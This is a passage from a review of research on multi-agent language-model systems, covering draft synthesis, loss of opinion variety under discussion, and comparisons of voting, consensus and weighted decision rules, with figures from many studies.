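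The version with simple fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with about 26% for agents taking turns. But the two scores may not cover the same tasks, because every score for the new method is a multiple of 1/45, while the comparison scores are consistent with 195 runs, three for each of the 65 tasks. In an appendix where both sets of scores are consistent with 195 runs, agents taking turns averaged 28.5% across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts averaged 73.1%, and the rule-based controller averaged 84.3%. These results come from a version without the method's statistical guarantee, so the guarantee does not seem to explain the accuracy.

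That guarantee concerns the choice of move. The system tries every available move from the same point in the discussion and calculates a score for uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and similar problems. A move's regret is how much worse its resulting score is than the best available. From n earlier discussions, the system sets a limit at the kth smallest regret, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

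With 19 earlier discussions and α = 0.1, k is 18. In a comparable new discussion, the controller's proposed move then has at least a 90% chance of falling within the limit. This holds for one round at a time, and low regret does not guarantee a correct answer.

Babu and colleagues attribute the gains to adapting the moves to the discussion. Their evidence is incomplete because they did not compare the controller with the simple two-round procedure. They also found that picking randomly among the moves within the limit still worked well, while removing the request to quieter agents caused the largest average drop. Much of the benefit may therefore come from repeatedly asking for unshared facts, whichever move the controller chooses.

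Hidden-profile tasks have one right answer, but a user's constraints can be scattered among agents in the same way. When agents plan an outing, one might know that the museum's lift is out of service on Saturday and another that its only other entrance has steps. Neither fact alone rules out the museum for a wheelchair user, but together they do.

### Merging drafts from one model or several

Synthesizers were popular well before these experiments, largely because of Wang and colleagues' 2024 mixture-of-agents results. Their system merged drafts from six open models and won a length-adjusted 65.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on the preference test described earlier. GPT-4o, the best single model in their comparison, won 57.5%. Merging drafts from six different models also worked better than merging six samples from one model, with win rates of 61.3% and 56.7%.

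Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, challenged the idea that the variety of models produced the gain. Their method, Self-MoA, had the same synthesizer merge six drafts from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models. It won 65.7%, against 59.1% for drafts from the mix of models and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. The researchers suggested that the earlier study's single-model test had used a weaker model.

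The 2024 results support that suggestion. The 56.7% for a single model matches the score Wang and colleagues reported for drafts from Qwen1.5 110B. With drafts from WizardLM, the score was 63.8%, higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

Choosing the best model is harder when different models excel at different tasks. Li, Lin and colleagues tested three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. Merging drafts from only the best model for each task gave an average score of 62.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best of 13 mixtures. But choosing the model for each task requires knowing in advance what kind of question the user will ask. Using the best all-round model for every task gave an average of 59.7%, slightly below the best mixture. Across more than 70 sets of drafts per benchmark, higher quality and greater variety were both associated with better results,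 but quality mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as variety.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that variety helps only if the system can pick out the best draft. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's drafts, O the average quality of its best draft, and B the quality of a strong single model. If a random choice scores 0 and a perfect choice scores 1, the selector must score more than

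(B − M) / (O − M)

for the team to beat the single model. If M is 60, B is 70 and O is 80, the selector must get more than halfway from random to perfect.

In an experiment on 42 tasks, a panel of judge models picked one draft from a mixed team, and that draft beat a single Claude Opus model in 81.0% of comparisons. A synthesized answer won only 17.9%. These figures partly reflect the judges' preferences, because judging also determined which drafts the team submitted. With independent judges, win rates fell by between 53% and 67%, but the methods ranked in much the same order.

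In their model, merging is no better than picking a draft at random. That cannot explain Self-MoA, in which drafts that would have won about 53% of the time on their own were merged into an answer that won 65.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that writing a new answer beat picking one. The difference may lie in how good each system's model is at selecting or synthesizing, which are separate skills. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), changing the synthesizer moved the win rate on the same type of preference test from 78.3% to 91.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong on its own but was the weakest synthesizer.

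A synthesizer can also stop pursuing the user's objective. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a system had to choose a legal chess move. When the synthesizer was OpenAI's o4-mini on a low reasoning setting, it commented on the quality of the drafts and gave no valid move.

### Reading complete solutions

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested whether it matters that mixture-of-agents systems keep their first drafts independent. It used 11 tasks that a program can score, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 50 cities. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

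The gain from interaction was the system's score minus the score of the same agents working independently. Scores ran from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known. In a chain, each agent revised the previous agent's solution. In a critique loop, one agent solved the task, another reviewed the solution and a third improved it. The table shows average gains on eight tasks. Its last two columns exclude one task, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and average the paper's rounded results for the other seven.

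| Arrangement | Same model | Mixed models | Same model, without Erdős | Mixed models, without Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Critique loop | +0.044 | −0.035 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Independent drafts, then a synthesizer | +0.012 | +0.016 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Across all eight tasks, reading one another's solutions helped teams built on one model but hurt teams that mixed models. Mixed teams avoided this loss when their agents drafted independently. Ann and colleagues call the loss the interaction tax. They argue that agents stay too close to the first complete solution they read, which wastes the variety of a mixed team.

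One task accounts for almost all of the pattern in the chain and the critique loop. When that task is excluded, debate still hurt mixed teams, but most of that loss came from circle packing, where debate was nearly as harmful to teams built on one model. Mixed teams are also held to a higher baseline, because the best of three different models' independent solutions is often good. The results support keeping the independent solutions and choosing the best, at least when a program can score them. They are weaker evidence that reading other solutions destroyed useful variety.

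The researchers' measurement of that variety has a similar weakness. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 for independent drafts to 0.229 after a synthesizer merged them, but in debate it was 0.312, almost the same as for the independent drafts.

The advantage of mixed teams also depends on the Erdős task, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. In a separate test on three tasks, using different models raised the score by 0.188, but without the Erdős task the gain was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.109 to +0.139. On the Erdős task, GPT-4o gave the same constant function every time, which scored better than most of the more elaborate attempts by Claude and Gemini. The mixed team did well on this task mainly because it included GPT-4o.

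Two other tasks had hard constraints, so they come closer to testing whether a group respects a user's requirements. In the knapsack task, agents had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed teams met the limit in all ten debates, compared with two of ten for single-model teams. In the other task, agents had to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, such as 5, 9 and 13. Mixed teams failed in all ten debates, while single-model teams succeeded in six.

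Ann and colleagues suggest that critique helps when a fault is easy to find. An agent can fix an overweight knapsack by removing an item, but finding three evenly spaced numbers requires checking many combinations. This explanation is plausible for the debates but does not fit another of their experiments, in which critique helped more on the task where faults were supposedly harder to find. When Gemini worked in a critique loop with copies of itself, valid solutions rose from 0% to 73% on the evenly spaced numbers and from 0% to 47% on the knapsack task.

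Critique was riskier when there was no broken rule to fix. The first round of Gemini's critique loop made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs on two tasks without such constraints, and in none of 30 runs on the two tasks with them. Asking agents to check the outing for steps may therefore be more useful than asking them generally to improve it.

### What synthesizers copy and drop

A synthesizer may combine drafts much less than its name suggests. Ann and colleagues compared each merged solution with the best draft. On five of seven tasks, the synthesizer copied that draft at least 80% of the time. It improved on the best draft in 60% of circle-packing runs, but produced a worse solution in 50% of runs on a task that involved finding a set of numbers with certain differences.

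Copying was often sensible because the synthesizer could see every draft's score. In one run, three agents proposed molecules that scored 0.828, 0.685 and 0.547 for how closely they resembled a drug, and the synthesizer chose the first. A synthesizer merging three plans for Saturday would have no scores and might favor the best-written plan.

A synthesizer can also fail to use correct material that is available to it. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* examined cases in which at least one of eight attempts was right but the merged answer was wrong. The synthesizer was MiniMax-M2.5, which could search through the attempts for evidence. In 13 of 19 failures on Humanity's Last Exam, it found the correct information but misinterpreted or ignored it. Plausible but wrong attempts misled it in only two of the 19.

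A merged result can look complete even when it omits a constraint, as in the earlier deployment example. Mazumder and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-4.1 mini merged three agents' work into a plan for a data system. One agent had included a 97-day retention period for raw data and a requirement to disguise personal identifiers. The final plan covered how to collect the data, where to host it and how heavily to use the processors, but left out both rules. In another case, the synthesizer dropped a rule about software sources that an agent had labeled a "Critical Security Constraint".

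The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such losses occur. In both, only one draft contained the rule. A synthesizer that treats repetition as a sign of importance would tend to drop such information. Giving it the user's original request would help with the wheelchair requirement, which the user stated, but not with the closed lift at the museum, which only one agent had discovered.

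## Measurements of how far discussion makes agents alike

A synthesizer can drop an idea that appears in only one draft. Discussion can remove the idea before synthesis, if the agent that had it gives it up after reading its peers' responses. When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether losing the idea helped the group. Other requests have no single right answer, such as a request for ten gift ideas or for the range of opinion on closing the high street to cars. For these, growing agreement doesn't show that the agents are becoming more accurate, so researchers measure how alike they become. The best studies also measure how alike the same agents become without discussion.

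### Compromise and one-sided agreement

Suppose five agents each have a stance on closing the high street, from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favor). The variance of their stances is the average squared distance from the group's mean. If the stances are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the mean is 0 and the variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1)/5, or 0.5. The table shows three ways a discussion could end.

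| | Stances | Variance | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Compromise | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided agreement | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two camps | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Variance falls to zero whether the agents compromise or all adopt one side's view, so only the last column distinguishes the two outcomes. Either would mislead a user who wanted the range of opinion. A compromise would make the report suggest that nobody cares much, while one-sided agreement would make it suggest that everybody agrees.

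The simplest mathematical models of opinion assume that each person moves toward the average of what they hear, so they predict compromise. Some language-model groups behave like this. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that five identical agents with different starting stances followed an averaging model almost perfectly. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found that discussion did not push groups toward an extreme in any of three baseline systems. When members started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their consensus moved 0.58 points toward the center of the scale.

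### Groups compared with the same agents alone

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) found that groups of agents often reached one-sided agreement. Each group had 25 agents, and each agent had a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and an assigned stance on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections. All the agents in a group ran on the same small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). They discussed the topic for ten rounds, and another model scored each agent's stance from its text. The assigned stances were balanced, so simple averaging would have left every group near neutral.

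Each group run had a matching solo run that started from the same round of texts, but in which each agent then saw only its own previous reply. Over ten rounds, the average variance fell from 0.573 to 0.324 for the solo agents, an average loss of 44% per run, and to 0.113 for the groups. The groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs.

On average, the groups lost 0.460 of variance and the solo agents lost 0.249, so more than half of the groups' loss also occurred without any discussion. Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance, so dropping that instruction may have caused some of the loss. Some may also come from leanings that all copies of a model share, similar to the shared errors found in the surveys of separate models. The groups' prompts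 differed from the solo agents' only by including peers' texts, so the groups' additional loss is good evidence that reading those texts reduced variety.

In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 among solo agents. The scoring model tended to rate texts as more extreme than a human annotator did, so it may have placed too many agents at the end of the scale. But it scored both group and solo runs, and in 98 of 108 runs the agents' self-declared stances also showed a greater loss in groups.

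Limiting whom the agents could read did not reliably prevent groups from ending on one side. When every agent read all the others, 21 of 36 groups did so. In a sparser network, where agents read about six others, 12 of 36 did. In a second network, with almost as few connections but arranged in two clusters, 20 did.

Larger and mostly newer models vary widely in how alike discussion makes their agents. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. They measured the spread of opinions by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which started at 0.47 for every group in the table.

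| Model | Final spread, alone | Final spread, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 5 agents became much more alike with discussion, but they converged just as much when they only answered the same survey repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept more variety with discussion than without it. Agents in the control had no peers and wrote no statements, so either change could explain the differences.

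The result for Opus also depended on the personas. In one condition, the researchers gave all ten agents firm positions on one side or the other. Every agent kept its side when alone, but after discussion only 60% of the Opus agents were still on theirs. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps with or without discussion. The study ran each condition only three to five times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

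Convergence matters to a user who wants agents to stand in for a real public. In *DEBATE* (2025), the average distance between members' private opinions rose by 0.02 in four-person human groups and fell by 0.44 in matching groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents. Agents also agree too readily on questions with right answers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found that showing agents their peers' messages raised full agreement on a logic puzzle from 31% to 87%, compared with 51% in human groups where everyone spoke.

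### Prompts that slow the loss

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to preserve variety by changing how agents read and respond to one another.

Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one. The system estimates how much the agent should trust its own view, based partly on whether two private replies agree. It includes this estimate in the prompt for the public reply, and raises it if several neighbors have followed the group without giving reasons.

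Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate shows each agent its peers' arguments with names removed and near-duplicates merged, and brings back recent arguments for a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent then answers twice, once with the arguments in favor first and once with those against first. Its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller amount. For example, if one answer would move an agent from 1 to 0.33 and the other to 0.67, it moves to 0.67. An agent that has not moved for two rounds must also respond to an argument for the opposite side.

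In Role-Grounding Reasoning, the simplest method, each agent first writes a sentence about how the issue looks from its role, then must use that sentence in its reasoning. The prompt also includes an instruction not to treat a view's popularity as a reason to adopt it.

| Remedy | Average final variance | Runs ending on one side | Runs that lost half their variance | Average round when they did |
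|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 53 | 105 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 46 | 89 | 3.9 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 5 | 91 | 4.0 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 47 | 84 | 3.6 |

All three remedies mostly delayed the loss of variance, by about a round on average. That average slightly understates their effect because it excludes runs that never lost half their variance, which were more common with a remedy. With Private Anchor, however, the delay appeared only in the public replies; the private ones lost half their variance at about the same round as replies from agents with no remedy.

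Order-balanced debate cut one-sided endings from 53 to 5, so it did more than delay the loss. But it did this partly by making agents more moderate, and its groups still ended with less variance than the solo agents' 0.324. It also blocks many changes of stance by design, whether or not the arguments for them are good. The researchers did not measure argument quality, so the agents may have kept their differences by becoming harder to persuade. The model that scored the results also helped decide which changes to allow, which makes the improvement less certain.

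Reminding agents of their original view can help too. In *DEBATE*, GPT-4o-mini agents lost about twice as much spread when the researchers removed each agent's first opinion and first post from its memory. Fadel and colleagues repeated each agent's initial stance in every prompt, so a reminder is not enough by itself.

### Code, hiring and peer review

Agents can also become alike when they score someone's work. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied panels that review computer code, job applicants or scientific papers over five rounds. They used three measures:

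- **Conformity:** the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarization:** the average score moves closer to either end of the scale.
- **Inertia:** the average score changes less than it did in the round before.

Suppose three reviewers score a paper 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, then 6, 7 and 8, and finally 7, 7 and 8. The variance falls from 2.67 to 0.67 to 0.22. The average rises from 6 to 7 to 7.33, a smaller increase each time. Polarization here means this movement of the average toward one end of the scale, not a split into opposing camps, since two equal camps would leave the average in the middle.

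All three applications showed these patterns, with models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2. In most settings the variance of scores fell by half or more. But the same patterns would appear if the panel were working as intended. When a programmer fixes a fault that one reviewer found, the scores should rise, move closer together and then stop changing. The researchers also compared each round with the previous one, not with reviewers working alone, so their measures cannot separate peer influence from the effect of repeated scoring. The effects on the final work are more informative.

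In the coding test, one agent wrote programs and four others reviewed them for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The test used 280 tasks designed to provoke security flaws. Review reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to 50%, but certain kinds became more common among programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, including one that lets an attacker redirect visitors to another website. These flaws became more common partly because the reviewers grew more lenient and partly because the programming agent kept reintroducing them. An individual user would still usually get safer code, but an attacker who learns one common flaw could exploit it in many users' unrelated programs.

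In the hiring test, four agents judged how well résumés fitted a job. The researchers made versions of each résumé that differed only in details suggesting gender or ethnicity, such as hobbies and languages. For two rounds, they instructed one agent to favor certain groups. The other agents' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instruction. Bias introduced in early rounds had more effect than the same bias introduced later. An employer who asked for the best match to the job would get a ranking that partly reflected candidates' apparent gender or ethnicity.

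The peer-review panels scored 1,950 submissions to a machine-learning conference. After discussion, reviewers of the same paper agreed more, but the average scores of different research fields moved further apart. The same fields gained or lost across models, which suggests that the models share a preference. Discussion might also have exposed real differences in quality, so the result does not prove unfairness.

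Ganesh and colleagues found that neither repeating the process with different random choices nor mixing models solved these problems. Repetition changed individual scores and programs, but the same failures returned. In the coding and peer-review experiments, mixing models meant giving different models to different jobs, such as programmer and reviewer, so the reviewers on a panel still shared one model. Only the hiring experiment gave each evaluator a different model, and the bias still spread.

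### Why groups produce similar ideas

Mixing models had a clearer benefit when the task was to produce ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups, usually of three agents, discuss a research topic and write one proposal. They repeated each arrangement 50 times on each of 20 topics, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set effectively contains. It is

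exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between ideas, divided by the number of ideas. For two ideas with similarity s, this gives values of (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the ideas have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and 1.38 if their similarity is 0.8.

| Group | All topics together | Within one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Students as equals | 8.08 | 2.76 |
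| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed levels of seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

Groups with a leader had the second most varied ideas when all topics were pooled, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that authority narrows ideas. But variety within a topic matters more to a user who has one topic in mind. The paper's appendices imply two different within-topic scores for groups without distinct roles. The higher score is more plausible, because further runs with more and less randomness gave scores close to it. If it is right, adding a leader substantially reduced the variety of ideas on a topic.

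Chen and colleagues attribute this to "structural coupling", meaning that agents who keep responding to one another end up exploring the same part of the problem. In one neuroscience session, the leader told one collaborator to discuss brain imaging and the other to cover limitations and ethics. Neither proposed another direction, and the final proposal recombined the leader's themes. On average, collaborators' contributions had a similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in the student groups. Senior researchers who talked as equals produced slightly more varied proposals than juniors did, so seniority alone did not have this effect.

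The evidence that separation preserves ideas is weaker. Groups whose agents wrote their first contributions without seeing anyone else's had more variety at the start of a discussion, but their final proposals within a topic were less varied than those from groups whose members could read everything from the start (2.67 against 3.13). With student personas, the two arrangements were about equal.

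The paper also argues that larger groups waste much of their potential variety, because the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The score itself rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32, so the fall is mostly a result of dividing by more agents. The score compared 50 proposals, one from each session regardless of group size, so there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

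Student groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 within a topic, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of 20 topics. A smaller test on five topics found no gain for student groups but a large gain for expert groups. These gains are compatible with mixed models failing in code review, because models can suggest different projects and still miss the same security flaw.

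Greater variety may lower quality somewhat. A DeepSeek-V3 judge rated the experts' proposals 8.50 out of 10 overall and the students' 7.88, but it rated the students' proposals as more workable. The same model wrote the proposals, so its ratings are a rough guide at best.

### Requests for options and requests for a decision

A user who asks for ideas can ignore the bad ones, so one excellent idea may be worth more than a high average quality. Variety increases the chance of finding that idea. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared ways of generating ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas.

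| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o writing long lists | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Separate sessions gave the least variety, even though no session could influence another. A likely reason is that each session started again from the ideas the model produces most often, while a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions. Keeping agents apart therefore prevents them from copying one another but does not make their ideas different. Using different models or personas does more to increase variety. Repeated refinement can also narrow a list. For example, many of the "bolder" products ended up with added scents.

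Variety is not valuable in itself. GPT-4's ideas were less varied than people's but seven times as likely to be in the top tenth by potential customers' ratings. The human ideas least like any of GPT-4's also tended to interest buyers less. If a user in a wheelchair asks for five Saturday outings, adding a castle without wheelchair access makes the list more varied but no more useful. Five versions of a visit to an accessible museum would respect the constraint but not give the user a real choice.

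When a user asks for a single outing, and the museum and the botanical garden would both suit the father, every agent settling on the museum does little harm. It becomes harmful if the system presents the agents' unanimity as evidence that the museum is better. The user may also dislike the choice, so it helps to save each agent's suggestion before the discussion, as with blind votes. In the groups that Fadel and colleagues studied, 62% to 69% of the loss of variance had occurred by the second round.

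## Trials that compare voting, consensus and other decision rules

A system needs a rule for turning its agents' suggestions into one answer, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose three agents rank option A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. A majority vote picks A by three votes to two. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B wins.

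Both results are defensible. Most agents like A best, but the other two like it least, and nobody ranks B below second. Under the Borda count, A would win by 3 points to 2 if C were not on the list. Adding C makes B win, even though every agent thinks C is worse than B. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the outcome without changing any agent's opinion. Other rules have other flaws. Tillmann cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

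Ranking the options can still protect a constraint that a majority vote would lose. In the first version of the Saturday outing, two of five agents named the castle and the other three each named a different step-free place. If those three rank the castle last of the four options, it gets 2 × 3 = 6 Borda points. The other three places share the remaining 24 points, so at least one gets 8 or more and beats the castle. Ranking works here only because most agents knew about the stairs. If three agents miss them and rank the castle first, it can win. It is safer to remove options that break a hard constraint before any vote.

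In an early comparison of such rules, *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found little difference between them. They surveyed 52 systems, most of which either let one agent decide or took a majority vote. They then tested ten rules on three multiple-choice benchmarks, with ten copies of one model ranking the options. On academic questions, a single GPT-4 ballot was right 75.6% of the time, a majority vote 82.5%, and each of the five other rules based on rankings 81.9%. Across eight models and the three benchmarks, the Borda count and majority voting differed in accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

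Copies of one model probably agree on their first choice most of the time, and when they do, almost any rule picks the same winner. The rules differed more in how they ranked the other options. The Borda count was among the best at ranking wrong options low, and majority voting was worse. This difference matters more to a user who needs to avoid the castle than to one who needs the single best museum.

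### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Agents can also vote on each requirement separately. Suppose three agents check a draft plan that must avoid steps and finish by five o'clock:

| | No steps? | Finished by five? | Accept the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The draft passes if the agents vote on each requirement separately and fails if they vote on the draft as a whole. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on the whole leaves the group unable to explain its decision, because for each requirement, a majority believes the draft meets it. An agent asked to revise the draft would not know what to fix.

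The better procedure depends on whether it is worse to reject a good draft or to accept a bad one. If each of three agents independently judges each requirement correctly 70% of the time, a draft that meets both requirements passes 61% of the time with separate votes and 49% with a vote on the whole. A draft that breaks one requirement passes 17% of the time with separate votes and 11% with a vote on the whole. Requiring all three agents to approve the whole draft would cut that 11% to about 1%, but only 12% of good drafts would pass. A user who can't manage stairs may prefer the stricter rules if the system can produce another draft.

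The same problem affects systems that merge an answer piece by piece. Suppose there is time for only two stops. One agent proposes the museum and the garden, another the museum and the river cruise, and a third the garden and the cruise. Each stop has two votes out of three, so a system that keeps every stop with a majority produces a three-stop plan, which exceeds the time limit even though each agent's proposal met it.

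The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* discusses a class of remedies called distance-based procedures. From the results that satisfy the stated rules, these choose the one that differs least from the members' judgments. In this example the three original plans tie, so the procedure would return one of them whole, as long as the time limit is one of the stated rules.

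### Voting against consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules. Three agents played different experts, all running on Llama 3 8B or all on Llama 3 70B. Under the consensus rules, they took turns to speak and stopped once enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they discussed for three rounds and then voted. The table shows whether voting or consensus scored higher on average, and by how many points. It leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

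| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Consensus, 2.3 | Voting, 1.1 |
| Harder academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Consensus, 4.9 | Consensus, 2.6 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | Consensus, 1.3 | Consensus, 0.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | Voting, 13.1 | Voting, 13.5 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | Voting, 0.2 | Voting, 1.0 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | Voting, 26.4 | Consensus, 1.3 |

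The researchers conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by an average of 2.8 points with the 8B model, and that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. The second figure is misleading because an appendix indicates that the 8B model failed to follow the prompt on the murder mysteries when it worked alone or under consensus. The gap disappeared with the 70B model, and multi-step reasoning showed almost no difference between voting and consensus with either model.

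Reading comprehension is therefore the only task on which voting had a large and repeated advantage. Some of the questions in that task have no answer in the text, and the 8B model did better on those under consensus. Groups seeking consensus may have been too ready to declare a question unanswerable, which would raise their scores on these questions and lower them on the rest.

Many of the smaller gaps between rules could be due to chance. With three agents, a rule that requires more than 50% agreement and one that requires more than 66% both need two agents, so they should perform alike, but their scores differed by up to 3.9 points. Discussions also averaged 1.4 rounds under consensus rules and 3.4 under voting rules, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the rule.

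Approval voting lets an agent vote for any number of answers, which seems suited to requests with several acceptable answers. The 8B agents tended to approve every answer. On MMLU, 59% of debates using this rule reached the five-round limit without a winner, and the system defaulted to the first agent's answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping answers varied, both on StrategyQA. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own answer before reading anyone else's, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Collective Improvement starts the same way, but in each later round agents see only the solutions from the round before. It raised accuracy by 7.4 points, though it works only with voting. Variety alone does not explain this gain, because telling agents to be more critical made their answers just as varied as Collective Improvement did but raised accuracy by only 1.1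 points.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis from the same project, also tested a single judge agent. The judge, like voting, did better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks.

In July 2026, *L-MAD* found a different pattern on legal questions. It tested groups of three agents on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a given statement. The consensus rule required unanimity, but accepted two-thirds agreement if time ran out. Under the voting rule, agents ranked the proposed solutions.

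| Model | One agent | Vote over three separate answers | Debate with consensus | Debate with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two 8B models. The researchers attribute this to capable agents using the discussion to correct one another, while weaker ones give in too early. But the 30B model and Qwen3 8B did best under different rules, even though the 30B model was no better when each worked alone. Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences, and the gaps of 2 to 4 points are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

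Another advantage of voting is that it can show disagreement, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong. With mid-sized models, unanimous votes in the legal study were right about 70% of the time. Split votes made up about a quarter of the total and were right 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A consensus rule would hide this disagreement, and a round of discussion before the vote can hide it too.

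### When a minority should win

Some rules give certain votes more weight, so that a minority can win. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weights from each agent's accuracy. For an agent that is right with probability a on questions with K options, the weight is

ln((K − 1)a / (1 − a))

On a question with two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The stronger agent therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. These weights are right only if the agents err independently, and the surveys of different models found that they don't. The weights are also based on past accuracy, which can't show that an agent usually in the minority happens to know about the castle's stairs.

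A system could instead decide case by case when to overrule the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 benchmark questions for two rounds. The agents still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Always siding with the majority therefore loses up to 10 points of accuracy, but the lone agent was wrong too often to side with every time.

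The researchers trained a small statistical model, rather than a language model, to decide when to overturn the majority vote. It uses 22 features of the debate record, including whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, how often other agents endorsed each side, and GPT-4o's scores for each side's reasoning. The model overturned 48 votes and was right in 39 cases (81.2%), which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided instead, it overturned 164 votes and was right in only 70 (42.7%).

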